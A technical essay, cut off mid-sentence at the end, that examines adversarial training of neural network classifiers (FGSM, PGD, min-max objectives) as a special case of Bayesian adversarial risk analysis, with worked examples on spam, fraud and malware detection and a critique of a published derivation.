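# Adversarial training of neural networks as a special case of Bayesian attacker modelling

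## What do adversarial training and a Bayesian model of the attacker each assume?

Adversarial training is the best-known way of fitting a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not cause wrong answers. During training, a program searches a fixed set of allowed changes for the one that does the most damage to each training input, and the developer fits the network to the changed inputs instead of the originals. A group of Bayesian statisticians, several of them at the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, argue that a defender should assign a probability to each attack and minimise the average loss over those attacks. They regard adversarial training as the special case in which the defender is certain which attack will come.

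### Training against the worst case

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of several labels. A neural network does this with many adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. To fit them, a developer chooses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the network does badly on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. In ordinary training, the developer looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the training examples.

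A neural network can be accurate and still easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) fitted a fairly simple network that correctly read 99% of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 62% after an attack on the images that takes little computation. One of the attacked digits still looks like a 2 to people, but the network labelled it a 7.

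A defence has to start from some statement of what the attacker may do. The common one is the perturbation ball: all inputs $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance by the largest change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), so their ball holds every image in which no pixel has moved by more than $\varepsilon$. Writing $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations $\delta$ and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of the data, they set the training problem as

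$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation in the formula holds $\theta$ fixed and finds the perturbation of one example that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of these maximum losses. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, each example gets its own worst perturbation, which depends on the true label and the current $\theta$. The imagined attacker is therefore a white-box attacker, who knows the model and its parameters.

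For networks of useful size nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in reasonable time, so developers approximate it by following the gradient of the loss. The simplest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

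The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in $x$, with gradient entries $g_i$, this would maximize the loss over the ball, because the loss changes by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$ and each term is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)$. The total increase would be $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, so over thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the loss. FGSM is based on the hypothesis that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work, and the success of such a crude attack is evidence for it. One network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

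Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ projects the input back to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step leaves it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss, whereas FGSM assumes the loss is linear. Adversarial training with PGD attacks each example in the current batch, updates $\theta$ as usual on the attacked versions, and repeats the process with the next batch.

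Any attack found this way gives only a lower bound on the true inner maximum, so the defence depends on PGD coming close to it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss may exist. Their best MNIST network had a robust accuracy (the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack) of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

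Under their formulation, if the loss is low for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, then no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the network, regardless of who carries it out or why. The formulation gives no guarantee for perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$. The 2017 abstract referred to protection "against any adversary", but in the abstract of the conference version Mądry and colleagues changed this to the more accurate "a well-defined class of adversaries". The objective does not account for the attacker's goals, the resources an attack requires or how likely one perturbation is compared with another.

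### Priors, point masses and expected utility

Those missing quantities are where a Bayesian would begin. Bayesian statisticians give every unknown quantity a probability distribution. For the parameters of a classifier, the prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what they believe before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data $D$ to give the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)$. To predict the label of a new input they average over the posterior,

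$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta,$$

so that every plausible setting of the parameters has a say in proportion to its probability.

For a large network that integral is expensive, and most developers settle for one value of $\theta$. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the value at which the posterior is highest. Taking logarithms turns it into a familiar problem:

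$$\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) - \log p(\theta)\Big].$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss over the training set, and the last term penalizes parameter values that the prior makes improbable. With a flat prior the penalty is constant, so ordinary training is a search for the MAP estimate. Predicting from the MAP estimate alone replaces the posterior with a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one value.

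To choose an action, a Bayesian needs a utility as well as beliefs. A utility is a number for how good each outcome is, and the Bayesian chooses the action whose utility is highest on average, given those beliefs. Suppose a filter gives an email an 80% chance of being spam, blocking a legitimate message loses 10 units of utility, and delivering a spam message loses 1. Blocking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and delivering has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the filter should deliver the message even though it is probably spam.

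### A defender who moves first

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) applies this reasoning to decisions against an intelligent opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) founded the approach, and most of its early uses were outside machine learning, in problems such as piracy and counter-terrorism. In the two-move version relevant here, a defender chooses a defence $d$, then an attacker sees $d$ and chooses an attack $a$. An uncertain outcome $s$ follows, and each side values it by its own utility. In machine learning, $d$ could be the parameters of a classifier and $a$ could be a change to its inputs.

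Each side judges the outcome by its own probabilities as well. Averaging over $s$ gives the defender's expected utility $\psi_D(d,a)$ and the attacker's,

$$\psi_A(d,a) = \int u_A(d,a,s)\,p_A(s \mid d,a)\,ds.$$

Game theory solves the problem backwards. For each defence $d$, the defender works out the attacker's best response, $a^*(d) = \arg\max_a \psi_A(d,a)$, and then picks the $d$ that maximises $\psi_D(d, a^*(d))$. The attacker observes the defence, so he doesn't need to know how the defender thinks. But the defender must know the attacker's utility $u_A$ and probabilities $p_A$ to find $a^*(d)$, and this is what the common knowledge assumption amounts to in this game.

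ARA drops it. The defender treats the attacker's utility and probabilities as unknowns, $U_A$ and $P_A$, and puts a joint distribution $F$ on them. The attacker's expected utility, now written $\Psi_A(d,a)$, becomes a random quantity in the defender's eyes, and so does the attack that maximises it. For a discrete set of attacks, the defender's forecast is

$$p(a \mid d) = \mathbb{P}_F\Big[a = \arg\max_{a'} \Psi_A(d,a')\Big],$$

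the probability, under $F$, that $a$ is the attacker's best response to $d$. The defender then chooses the $d$ that maximises $\int \psi_D(d,a)\,p(a \mid d)\,da$.

In practice, the defender computes the forecast by simulation. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) gives a step-by-step algorithm for a closely related game. The defender draws a utility and a set of probabilities from $F$, finds the best attack for an attacker who has them, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack is best estimates its probability.

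A small invented example shows how much these choices matter. A spammer gains 1 unit for each delivered message, and the defender wants as little spam delivered as possible. An unchanged message gets past either filter, A or B, with probability 0.2. Adding a few harmless words lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.05 units and raises this probability to 0.5 under filter A, but only to 0.3 under filter B. A full rewrite raises it to 0.9 under either filter and lowers the payoff by $c$ units, an amount the defender does not know.

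| What the defender supposes about the spammer | Spam delivered, filter A | Spam delivered, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the most damaging attack | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maximises profit, with known cost c = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Maximises profit, with known cost c = 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximises profit, with c anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two filters are equally good in the worst case. A defender who treats the cost as known will choose A or B depending on a difference of 0.1 in its value, which nobody has told her. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, report the same sensitivity in game-theoretic solutions generally. The ARA figures in the last row also show why the forecast is conditional on $d$. Under filter A the spammer rewrites with probability 0.45. Filter B makes the cheap trick less rewarding, so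 the probability of a rewrite rises to 0.65 and the apparent improvement disappears. A defender who used the forecast for A when assessing B would have expected only 0.57 of the spam to arrive.

Game theorists model an opponent with unknown aims using a Bayesian game, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. The attacker has a private "type" that fixes the attacker's utility and probabilities, and the players share a prior over types. Banks and colleagues prove that, when the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defence, the defender's optimal choice in such a game is the same as the ARA solution. The proof swaps the order of two integrals, which shows that averaging over types, with each type responding optimally, is the same as averaging over attacks with weights $p(a \mid d)$. So in the game most relevant to adversarial training, ARA gives the same answer as Bayesian game theory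 but differs in where the distribution comes from. ARA differs more from the version of the game in which the defender knows the attacker's utilities.

### The case against common knowledge

The application to machine learning began with classifiers for security. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between a classifier and an adversary as a game in which each player knows all of the other's parameters, and they noted how strong that assumption was. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the model without it. David Rios Insua, Roi Naveiro, Víctor Gallego and Jason Poulos extended the argument to machine learning in general in 2020. In the journal article that followed, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2023) again call common knowledge unrealistic in typical security settings. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues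 (2024) published a Bayesian treatment of classification, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks*. Its 2020 preprint, *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, is based on the same objection.

Naveiro and colleagues use distributions to represent what the attacker knows and wants, because people who attack security systems hide both. Fraudsters switch to many smaller transactions when they find that one huge one sets off an alarm. The bank sees the transactions, but not what the fraudsters earn, what each evasion costs them or how likely they think they are to be caught. If it knew all this, Naveiro and colleagues point out, it could compute which attack the fraudster would make on each transaction, and every attack probability in its model would be 1 or 0. In their model, the attacker's gains follow gamma distributions, whose mean and spread an analyst can set by judgement.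 The attacker's estimate of the chance of detection follows a beta distribution centred on the classifier's own estimate.

Spam and malware have the same structure, and in both, an attack that the defender failed to anticipate does harm. In 2020 Rios Insua and colleagues tested a standard spam filter against a spammer who adds a single word common in legitimate mail. Accuracy fell from 89% to 76%, and the share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, ran malicious programs through a free tool that rewrites their code without changing what they do, and the accuracy of their detector fell by about 31%. The detector receives only the rewritten program. To infer the original, its operator needs a probability for each possible disguise, and attackers have no motive to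 reveal which disguises they favour.

Rios Insua and colleagues also questioned, in 2020, the assumption about what the attacker knows. FGSM needs the network's architecture and weights, and they argued that outside attackers almost never have such complete information, though insiders might. This objection is separate from their doubts about the defender's knowledge. The two-move game assumes that the attacker sees the defence, so a defender can accept the white-box assumption and still be unsure what the attacker will do with that knowledge.

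Banks and colleagues list several further complaints about game theory, including that its solutions are pessimistic and expensive because they suppose the opponent will do the most damage possible. They concede that none of these complaints is decisive, and that the forecast of the opponent's action is the hardest part of ARA to obtain. A bank that cannot learn a fraudster's costs must still put a distribution on them, and a poor distribution can mislead it just as a wrong point value can. Their case looks strongest where attackers have recognisable gains and expenses, as in fraud. It is harder to apply to a benchmark of photographs, where there is no particular attacker and no budget to estimate.

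*SHERLOC* (2026), by researchers outside the group, shares part of the diagnosis. It observes that defences built around one fixed description of the attacker protect little when the real attacker differs, and proposes to infer the attacker's characteristics and build the defence from them. Its experiments cover linear and polynomial models, not deep networks. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) criticise adversarial training itself because its deterministic search for the worst case leaves out the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's strategy. They recover adversarial training from their own model by putting a point mass on the attack and using a point estimate for $\theta$.

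## How does min-max training follow from certainty about the attacker?

A Bayesian can derive adversarial training by treating the network's parameters $\theta$ either as a decision or as an unknown quantity. In the first case, she picks the network with the lowest expected loss, and certainty about the attacker turns the expected loss into the min-max objective. In the second, she first computes a posterior for $\theta$, as Arce and colleagues do. Both derivations arrive at the right formula, but the second has a gap partway through.

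### Choosing a network when the attacker has no secrets

In the two-move game, let the defence $d$ be $\theta$, and let the attack be a rule that turns each example $(x,y)$ into a changed input $x'$. If the defender's utility is minus the training loss, she wants to minimise

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\int L(\theta,x',y)\,p(x'\mid x,y,\theta)\,dx'\right].$$

The attack distribution $p(x'\mid x,y,\theta)$ is the forecast $p(a\mid d)$ for a single example. The defender derives it from $F$, her joint distribution over the attacker's utility and probabilities.

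Now suppose that $F$ leaves her in no doubt. The attacker gains exactly what she loses, and he knows $\theta$ and the label $y$. He may use any input in the perturbation ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$ free of charge and nothing outside it, and he always finds the best one. Every draw from $F$ then gives the same best response,

$$x^*(\theta,x,y) = \arg\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,z,y),$$

and the forecast is a point mass at $x^*$. To average a loss over a point mass is to evaluate it at that point, so

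$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x^*(\theta,x,y),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta,z,y)\Big].$$

Minimising this over $\theta$ is adversarial training.

In 2020 Rios Insua and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a sequential game in which the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) likewise showed that, under full common knowledge, the Bayesian model of Dalvi and colleagues' spam game reduces to their 2004 formula.

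| Assumption | What it settles | An attacker who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| His gain is the defender's loss | The attacker's utility | A fraudster who profits only when fraud passes as legitimate |
| He knows θ | His beliefs about the network's answers | An outsider who practises on a different network |
| He knows the label | Which loss he tries to raise | Someone who alters photographs in bulk without looking at them |
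| He may use the whole ball, and only the ball, at no cost | The available attacks and their prices | A spammer who loses sales with every word he changes |
| He optimises perfectly | The step from what he wants to what he does | An attacker who stops after one gradient step |

The assumption about the attacker's gain is stronger than it looks, because under it adversarial training attacks legitimate emails too. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, the attacker benefits only when the classifier mistakes a bad item for a good one, so he leaves good items alone. The attack distribution for a legitimate email is therefore a point mass on the original email.

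Even an attacker who wants mistakes of every kind may not want the highest cross-entropy. In a problem with three labels, the network might give the true label a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each at one point in the ball. At another point, it might give the true label 0.40 and one wrong label 0.60. Cross-entropy is higher at the first point (1.08 against 0.92), but an attacker who counts mistakes would choose the second, because the network answers incorrectly only there.

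Min-max training requires certainty about the attacker's response, which is a weaker assumption than certainty about his utility. When attacks are free, any attacker whose gain rises with the loss will pick the same $x^*$, whether he earns ten euros from it or ten thousand. The defender can therefore be quite unsure of the attacker's utility, with $F$ spread over many possible attackers, as long as they would all respond in the same way. If attacks cost something, the attacker weighs his gain against the cost, so uncertainty about his earnings makes the defender uncertain about his attack.

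### A point mass that moves

Being certain how the attacker will respond to the defender's choice is different from being certain which attack he will make. Suppose, as a toy problem, that the loss is $(z-\theta)^2$, where the defender chooses $\theta$ and the attacker chooses $z$ between −1 and 1. A defender who is sure the attacker will choose $z=1$, whatever she does, would set $\theta=1$ and expect a loss of 0. But an attacker who sees $\theta=1$ will choose $z=-1$, and the loss will be 4. A defender who is sure the attacker will respond by maximizing the loss knows that it will be $(1+|\theta|)^2$, so she sets $\theta=0$ and accepts a loss of 1.

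Adversarial training corresponds to the more careful defender. She is certain about the function $x^*(\theta,x,y)$, so the training program has to compute new attacks after every update of $\theta$. A developer who generates adversarial examples once, against an earlier version of the network, and then trains on them is closer to the defender who expects $z=1$ regardless.

The toy problem also has a tie at $\theta=0$, where the attacks $z=1$ and $z=-1$ are equally bad. A defender who thinks the attacker will choose either with equal probability has the same expected loss as one who is certain of either attack. In general, no attack in the ball has a loss above the maximum, so the expected loss equals the maximum exactly when the attack distribution puts all its probability on attacks that reach it. A point mass on one of these attacks is therefore sufficient for the min-max objective but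 not necessary. Such ties arise easily in images. For example, if the network ignores a corner pixel, the attacker can set it anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of its original value without changing the loss.

Attacks that tie for the highest loss can have different gradients in $\theta$. In the toy problem at $\theta=0$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is −2 under the attack $z=1$ and +2 under $z=-1$. A program that trains on $z=1$ alone will step away from $\theta=0$, although that is the best choice, and will probably step back when the worst attack changes sides. Averaged over the coin toss, the derivative is zero, as it should be at a minimum. So at some min-max solutions, a defender who is unsure which of several equally bad attacks will come is a better description of the optimum than one who is certain. This difficulty does not arise when a single attack is strictly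 the worst and the loss is smooth. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result about maxima, the program can then hold $x^*$ fixed while it computes the gradient in $\theta$.

This argument assumes that someone can find $x^*$. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, note that finding the lowest probability of the true label inside the ball is an NP-complete problem, and PGD and FGSM give only lower bounds on the maximum loss. We can describe a defender who trains on such attacks either as certain that the attacker is perfect but underestimating the damage he can do, or as certain that he uses the same attack algorithm, in which case her expected loss is exact.

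The preprint *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* took the latter view of FGSM five years before Arce and colleagues published their derivation. It observes that adversarial training with FGSM amounts to sampling from a point mass at the FGSM update,

$$p(x'\mid x) = \delta\big(x' - (x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x,\theta))\big),$$

where $\delta$ denotes the point mass, and the minus sign appears because the loss is minus the log-probability. The remark is correct, but it is only a remark. It concerns the one-step attack, and the min-max objective does not come into it. Gallego Alcalá repeated it in 2021.

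PGD fits the description less well when it starts from a random point in the ball, because its end point is then random too and the implied attack distribution is not a point mass. Mądry and colleagues found scattered end points with similar losses, so a distribution over those points seems to give almost the same objective as a point mass on any one of them.

Wicker and colleagues computed an upper bound on the maximum loss. They start with a box that contains every allowed input and pass it through the network layer by layer, multiplying the centre of the box by the layer's weights and the half-width by their absolute values. This technique, interval bound propagation, yields a range that contains every possible output. They then take the lowest score in the range for the true label and the highest score for each of the others. The resulting loss is at least as high as the true maximum,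 so a low value guarantees a low loss on every allowed input, which PGD cannot do. The bound has no exact counterpart in the Bayesian model, though, because every attack distribution inside the ball has an expected loss no higher than the true maximum. A defender who trains on a loose bound is therefore preparing for more damage than any attacker in the ball could cause.

### Proposition 3, line by line

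Arce and colleagues start from a posterior for $\theta$, and they set out the reduction as Proposition 3 in their supplement. For defence during training, they imagine an attacked input $x_i'$ standing between each training input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. A "channel" $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ turns $x_i$ into $x_i'$, and the network then generates the label from $x_i'$. Nobody observes $x_i'$, so they average over it to get the likelihood:

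$$p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big].$$

Bayes' rule then gives, up to a constant,

$$\log p(\theta\mid D) = \log p(\theta) + \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x_i'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,\theta)}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big].$$

From here the proof runs as follows.

1. Define the loss as the negative log-likelihood, $L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$, which is cross-entropy. Let $x_i^*$ be the input in the ball around $x_i$ with the highest loss for the label $y_i$.
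2. Replace the channel with a point mass at $x_i^*$. The expectation collapses, and each term of the sum becomes $\log p(y_i\mid x_i^*,\theta) = -L(\theta,x_i^*,y_i)$.
3. Replace the posterior with its mode, the MAP estimate. The task is now to minimise $\sum_i L(\theta,x_i^*,y_i) - \log p(\theta)$.
4. Make the prior flat, so that $-\log p(\theta)$ is a constant and drops out.
5. Put the definition of $x_i^*$ back in. The result is $\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} L(\theta,z,y_i)$, which is adversarial training on the training set.

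Only step 2 concerns the attacker. Steps 3 and 4 are the same steps that turn an ordinary Bayesian classifier into ordinary training. The flat prior is convenient but not necessary. In their experiments, Arce and colleagues give every weight a standard normal prior, for which $-\log p(\theta)$ is half the sum of the squared weights, plus a constant. Developers often add this penalty, called weight decay, anyway.

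They also point out that a different prior reproduces adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's raw scores for a clean input and for its attacked version. Calling this a prior seems a stretch, because it contains the training inputs and the attacks on them and so cannot represent what anyone believed about $\theta$ before seeing the data. It is easier to understand as a second term in the loss.

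The decision-theoretic derivation had no counterpart to step 3. A defender choosing a network must select one value of $\theta$, and she can be certain about the attacker without treating $\theta$ as known.

### Probabilities that do not add up to one

The problem with step 2 is that the worst attack $x_i^*$ depends on the label, whereas the channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ depends only on the input and the network. To choose the worst attack, the attacker has to know which label to make improbable. He cannot know this in the model, because the network generates the label from the input he has already attacked.

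Real attacks happen in the opposite order, because a message is spam before the spammer edits it. Arce and colleagues use that order in a separate model, for defences that work when the classifier is in use. In that model, the attack does not influence the labels of clean training data, so fitting the network to those data is ordinary training. Reversing the order brings the attack into the likelihood. The preprint *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* puts the label first in its general model, where the attack distribution is $p(x'\mid x,y)$. In its FGSM formula, however, $y$ appears only on the right-hand side.

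Suppose one ignores the ordering and lets the attack use the label. The supposed likelihood of each label is then its probability at its own worst input,

$$m(y\mid x,\theta) = \min_{z\in B_\varepsilon(x)} p(y\mid z,\theta).$$

Suppose there are two labels and the probability of label 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 inside the ball, so its minimum is 0.3. The probability of label 0 is lowest where that of label 1 is highest, so its minimum is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These minimums add up to 0.6, but the probabilities of all possible labels should add up to 1.

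In general, the minima sum to less than one whenever the attacker can change the network's output probabilities. At any fixed point $z_0$ in the ball, $m(y\mid x,\theta)$ is at most $p(y\mid z_0,\theta)$ for every label, and the probabilities at $z_0$ sum to one. So the minima sum to at most one, with equality only if the network returns the same probabilities everywhere in the ball. With two labels, the shortfall is the width of the range of either label's probability, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the example.

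The shortfall matters because it varies with $\theta$; a constant one would cancel in Bayes' rule. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) shows that weighting a prior by exp(−loss) is ordinary Bayesian updating if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Such a term would multiply $m$ by a fixed weight for each label, $w_1$ or $w_0$. Consider a network that ignores its input and always gives label 1 the probability $q$. Its weighted sum, $w_1 q + w_0(1-q)$, equals 1 for more than one value of $q$ only if both weights are 1. With those weights, the network in the example still sums to 0.6, so no such term can correct the shortfall for a family that contains all these networks.

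Dividing by the sum produces a valid likelihood, but training on it is no longer adversarial training. The fragile network in the example would get 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for each label, a loss of 0.69. A network that outputs 0.5 throughout the ball has the same loss. Under adversarial training, the fragile network has a loss of 1.20 and the constant one has a loss of 0.69, so the constant one is favoured. In this case, normalisation removes the entire penalty for sensitivity to perturbations.

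A channel that ignores the label also gives a valid likelihood. But then the attacked input must be the same for both labels, and an input that lowers the probability of label 1 to 0.3 raises that of label 0 to 0.7.

Wicker and colleagues had run into the same problem four years earlier. Their "robust likelihood" takes the lowest probability of the true label in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ and averages it over a distribution for $\varepsilon$. With one fixed radius and a maximum-likelihood fit, it gives the min-max objective. They stress that it is a "well defined probability" because it is a marginal, meaning an average over $\varepsilon$. But if the label probabilities sum to less than 1 at some radii, averaging over those radii cannot bring the sum back to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is equally likely to be zero or the radius in the example, the probabilities of the two labels sum to 0.5 ×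 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

An improper likelihood does not change the network that adversarial training finds, since steps 3 to 5 are correct as optimisation whatever one calls the objective. Some evidence from a related problem also suggests that such a likelihood need not explain odd behaviour in practice. Bayesian neural networks often predict better when their developers artificially sharpen the posterior, which is called the cold posterior effect. One suspected cause was data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the inputs, which also leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built models with valid likelihoods for augmented data, and the effect persisted.

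The gap matters for the claim that adversarial training is a special case of a Bayesian model. A posterior built from $m$ does not follow from any joint distribution of parameters and labels, so its spread does not measure uncertainty about $\theta$ in the usual sense. The same objection applies to any less extreme channel whose attacks use the true label.

### Doing without the likelihood

The decision-theoretic derivation avoids the problem because it doesn't use the probability of a label given an attack. The data distribution supplies $x$ and $y$ together, the attacker sees both, and the defender suffers the loss. Only the attack distribution $p(x'\mid x,y,\theta)$ has to sum to one, over the attacked inputs and separately for each label, and a point mass does so. In the two-label example, the two labels have different worst inputs, but each gives a loss of 1.20, so the expected loss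 is 1.20 however common the labels are. The derivation also works for losses that aren't the logarithm of a probability, such as one that counts mistakes.

It yields a single network, however, and somebody who wants a posterior over networks needs another argument. A possible one comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They consider a parameter that a loss function defines, in the way that the median of a population is the number with the smallest average absolute error. To update a prior $\pi$ after seeing data $D$, they choose the distribution $\nu$ that minimises

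$$\int l(\theta,D)\,\nu(d\theta) + \mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The integral is the expected loss under $\nu$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $\nu$ has moved from the prior. The solution is

$$\pi(\theta\mid D) \propto \exp\{-l(\theta,D)\}\,\pi(\theta).$$

If $l$ is a negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues argue for the KL term on grounds of coherence, meaning that the answer should be the same whether the data arrive together or one at a time.

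For adversarial training, take $l$ to be the sum of the worst-case losses. Then exp(−$l$) is the product of the minima $m(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$, and the updated distribution has the same formula as the posterior in step 2. Its justification is different. The unknown quantity is now the network that would have the lowest average worst-case loss over the whole population, and nobody has to claim that $m$ is the probability of a label. With a flat prior, the mode is again the network that adversarial training looks for. (For a typical network the flat prior allows only a mode. A hidden unit that never switches on can have an outgoing weight of any size without affecting the loss, so the total mass is infinite. A normal prior cures this.)

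The repair requires the analyst to choose a multiplier for the loss, known as the learning rate, because no probability model determines the right scale. Under a flat prior, doubling the loss narrows the distribution without moving its mode. Bissiri and colleagues regard the resulting distribution as a valid statement of belief about $\theta$. McAlinn and Takanashi answer that, unless the loss is a negative log-likelihood, it is a "decision posterior", a rule for picking $\theta$ at random. They add that someone who simply maximises expected utility would not want to randomise, except between equally good options, and would choose the best $\theta$, as the defender in the decision-theoretic derivation does.

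Bayesians often compare models by the normalising constant of the posterior, which for a true likelihood is the probability that the model gave to the data. McAlinn and Takanashi show that the constant has no such meaning for a general loss. With worst-case losses it would be misleading, because enlarging the ball never raises $m$ for any network or example, so the constant never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. A defender who used it to choose $\varepsilon$ would never find evidence for an attacker, however many there were. She has to choose $\varepsilon$ from what she believes about the attacker.

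## Which average over attacks should replace the worst case?

A defender who is unsure which attack will come must combine the losses from the possible attacks into one number to minimise. If the defender is certain of the attack, the attack distribution is a point mass and the common ways of combining losses all give the same number, so deriving adversarial training from this case doesn't show which one to use. They give different numbers when two possible attacks cause different losses.

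### Five objectives, three attacks

Let $L = L(\theta,x',y)$ be the loss on one training example after an attack. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over a reference distribution $r$ of attacks that does not depend on $\theta$. A common choice for $r$ is the uniform distribution over the perturbation ball. Two of the objectives below also have a parameter $\gamma>0$, and raising it gives more weight to damaging attacks.

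Suppose that $r$ gives equal probability to three attacks with losses of 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3, and set $\gamma=1$.

| Objective | Formula | Value | Weight on the gradient of each loss (0.1, 0.7, 2.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log of the average likelihood | $-\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-L}]$ | 0.69 | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 |
| Average loss | $\mathbb{E}[L]$ | 1.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Entropic objective | $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$ | 1.47 | 0.08, 0.15, 0.76 |
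| Average loss under the Gibbs attack distribution | $\mathbb{E}[L e^{\gamma L}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$ | 1.87 | −0.06, −0.03, 1.09 |
| Maximum | $\max L$ | 2.30 | 0, 0, 1 |

For the average likelihood, the defender averages the probabilities that the network gives to the true label after each attack (0.90, 0.50 and 0.10). The average is 0.50, and −log 0.50 = 0.69. For the entropic objective, she averages the exponentials of the losses (1.11, 2.01 and 9.97). The average is 4.36, and log 4.36 = 1.47. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the Gibbs attack distribution, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.76, and the average loss under it is 1.87.

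The defender in the two-move game minimises an expected loss. If she thinks the attacker draws from $r$ whatever network she deploys, her objective is the average loss. If she thinks he chooses damaging attacks more often, it could be the Gibbs average. The entropic objective suits a risk-averse defender. Suppose the harm to her is the exponential of $\gamma$ times the total loss over the training set, and attacks on different examples are independent. Minimising her expected harm is then the same as minimising the sum of the entropic objectives, because the logarithm of the expected harm splits into one term per example. The entropic objective is also a DRO problem in which the attacker incurs a penalty for departing from $r$.

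The last column of the table shows how much each attack counts when the training program updates $\theta$. The negative weights in the Gibbs row look like an error but are correct. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, derive the gradient of this objective, which is

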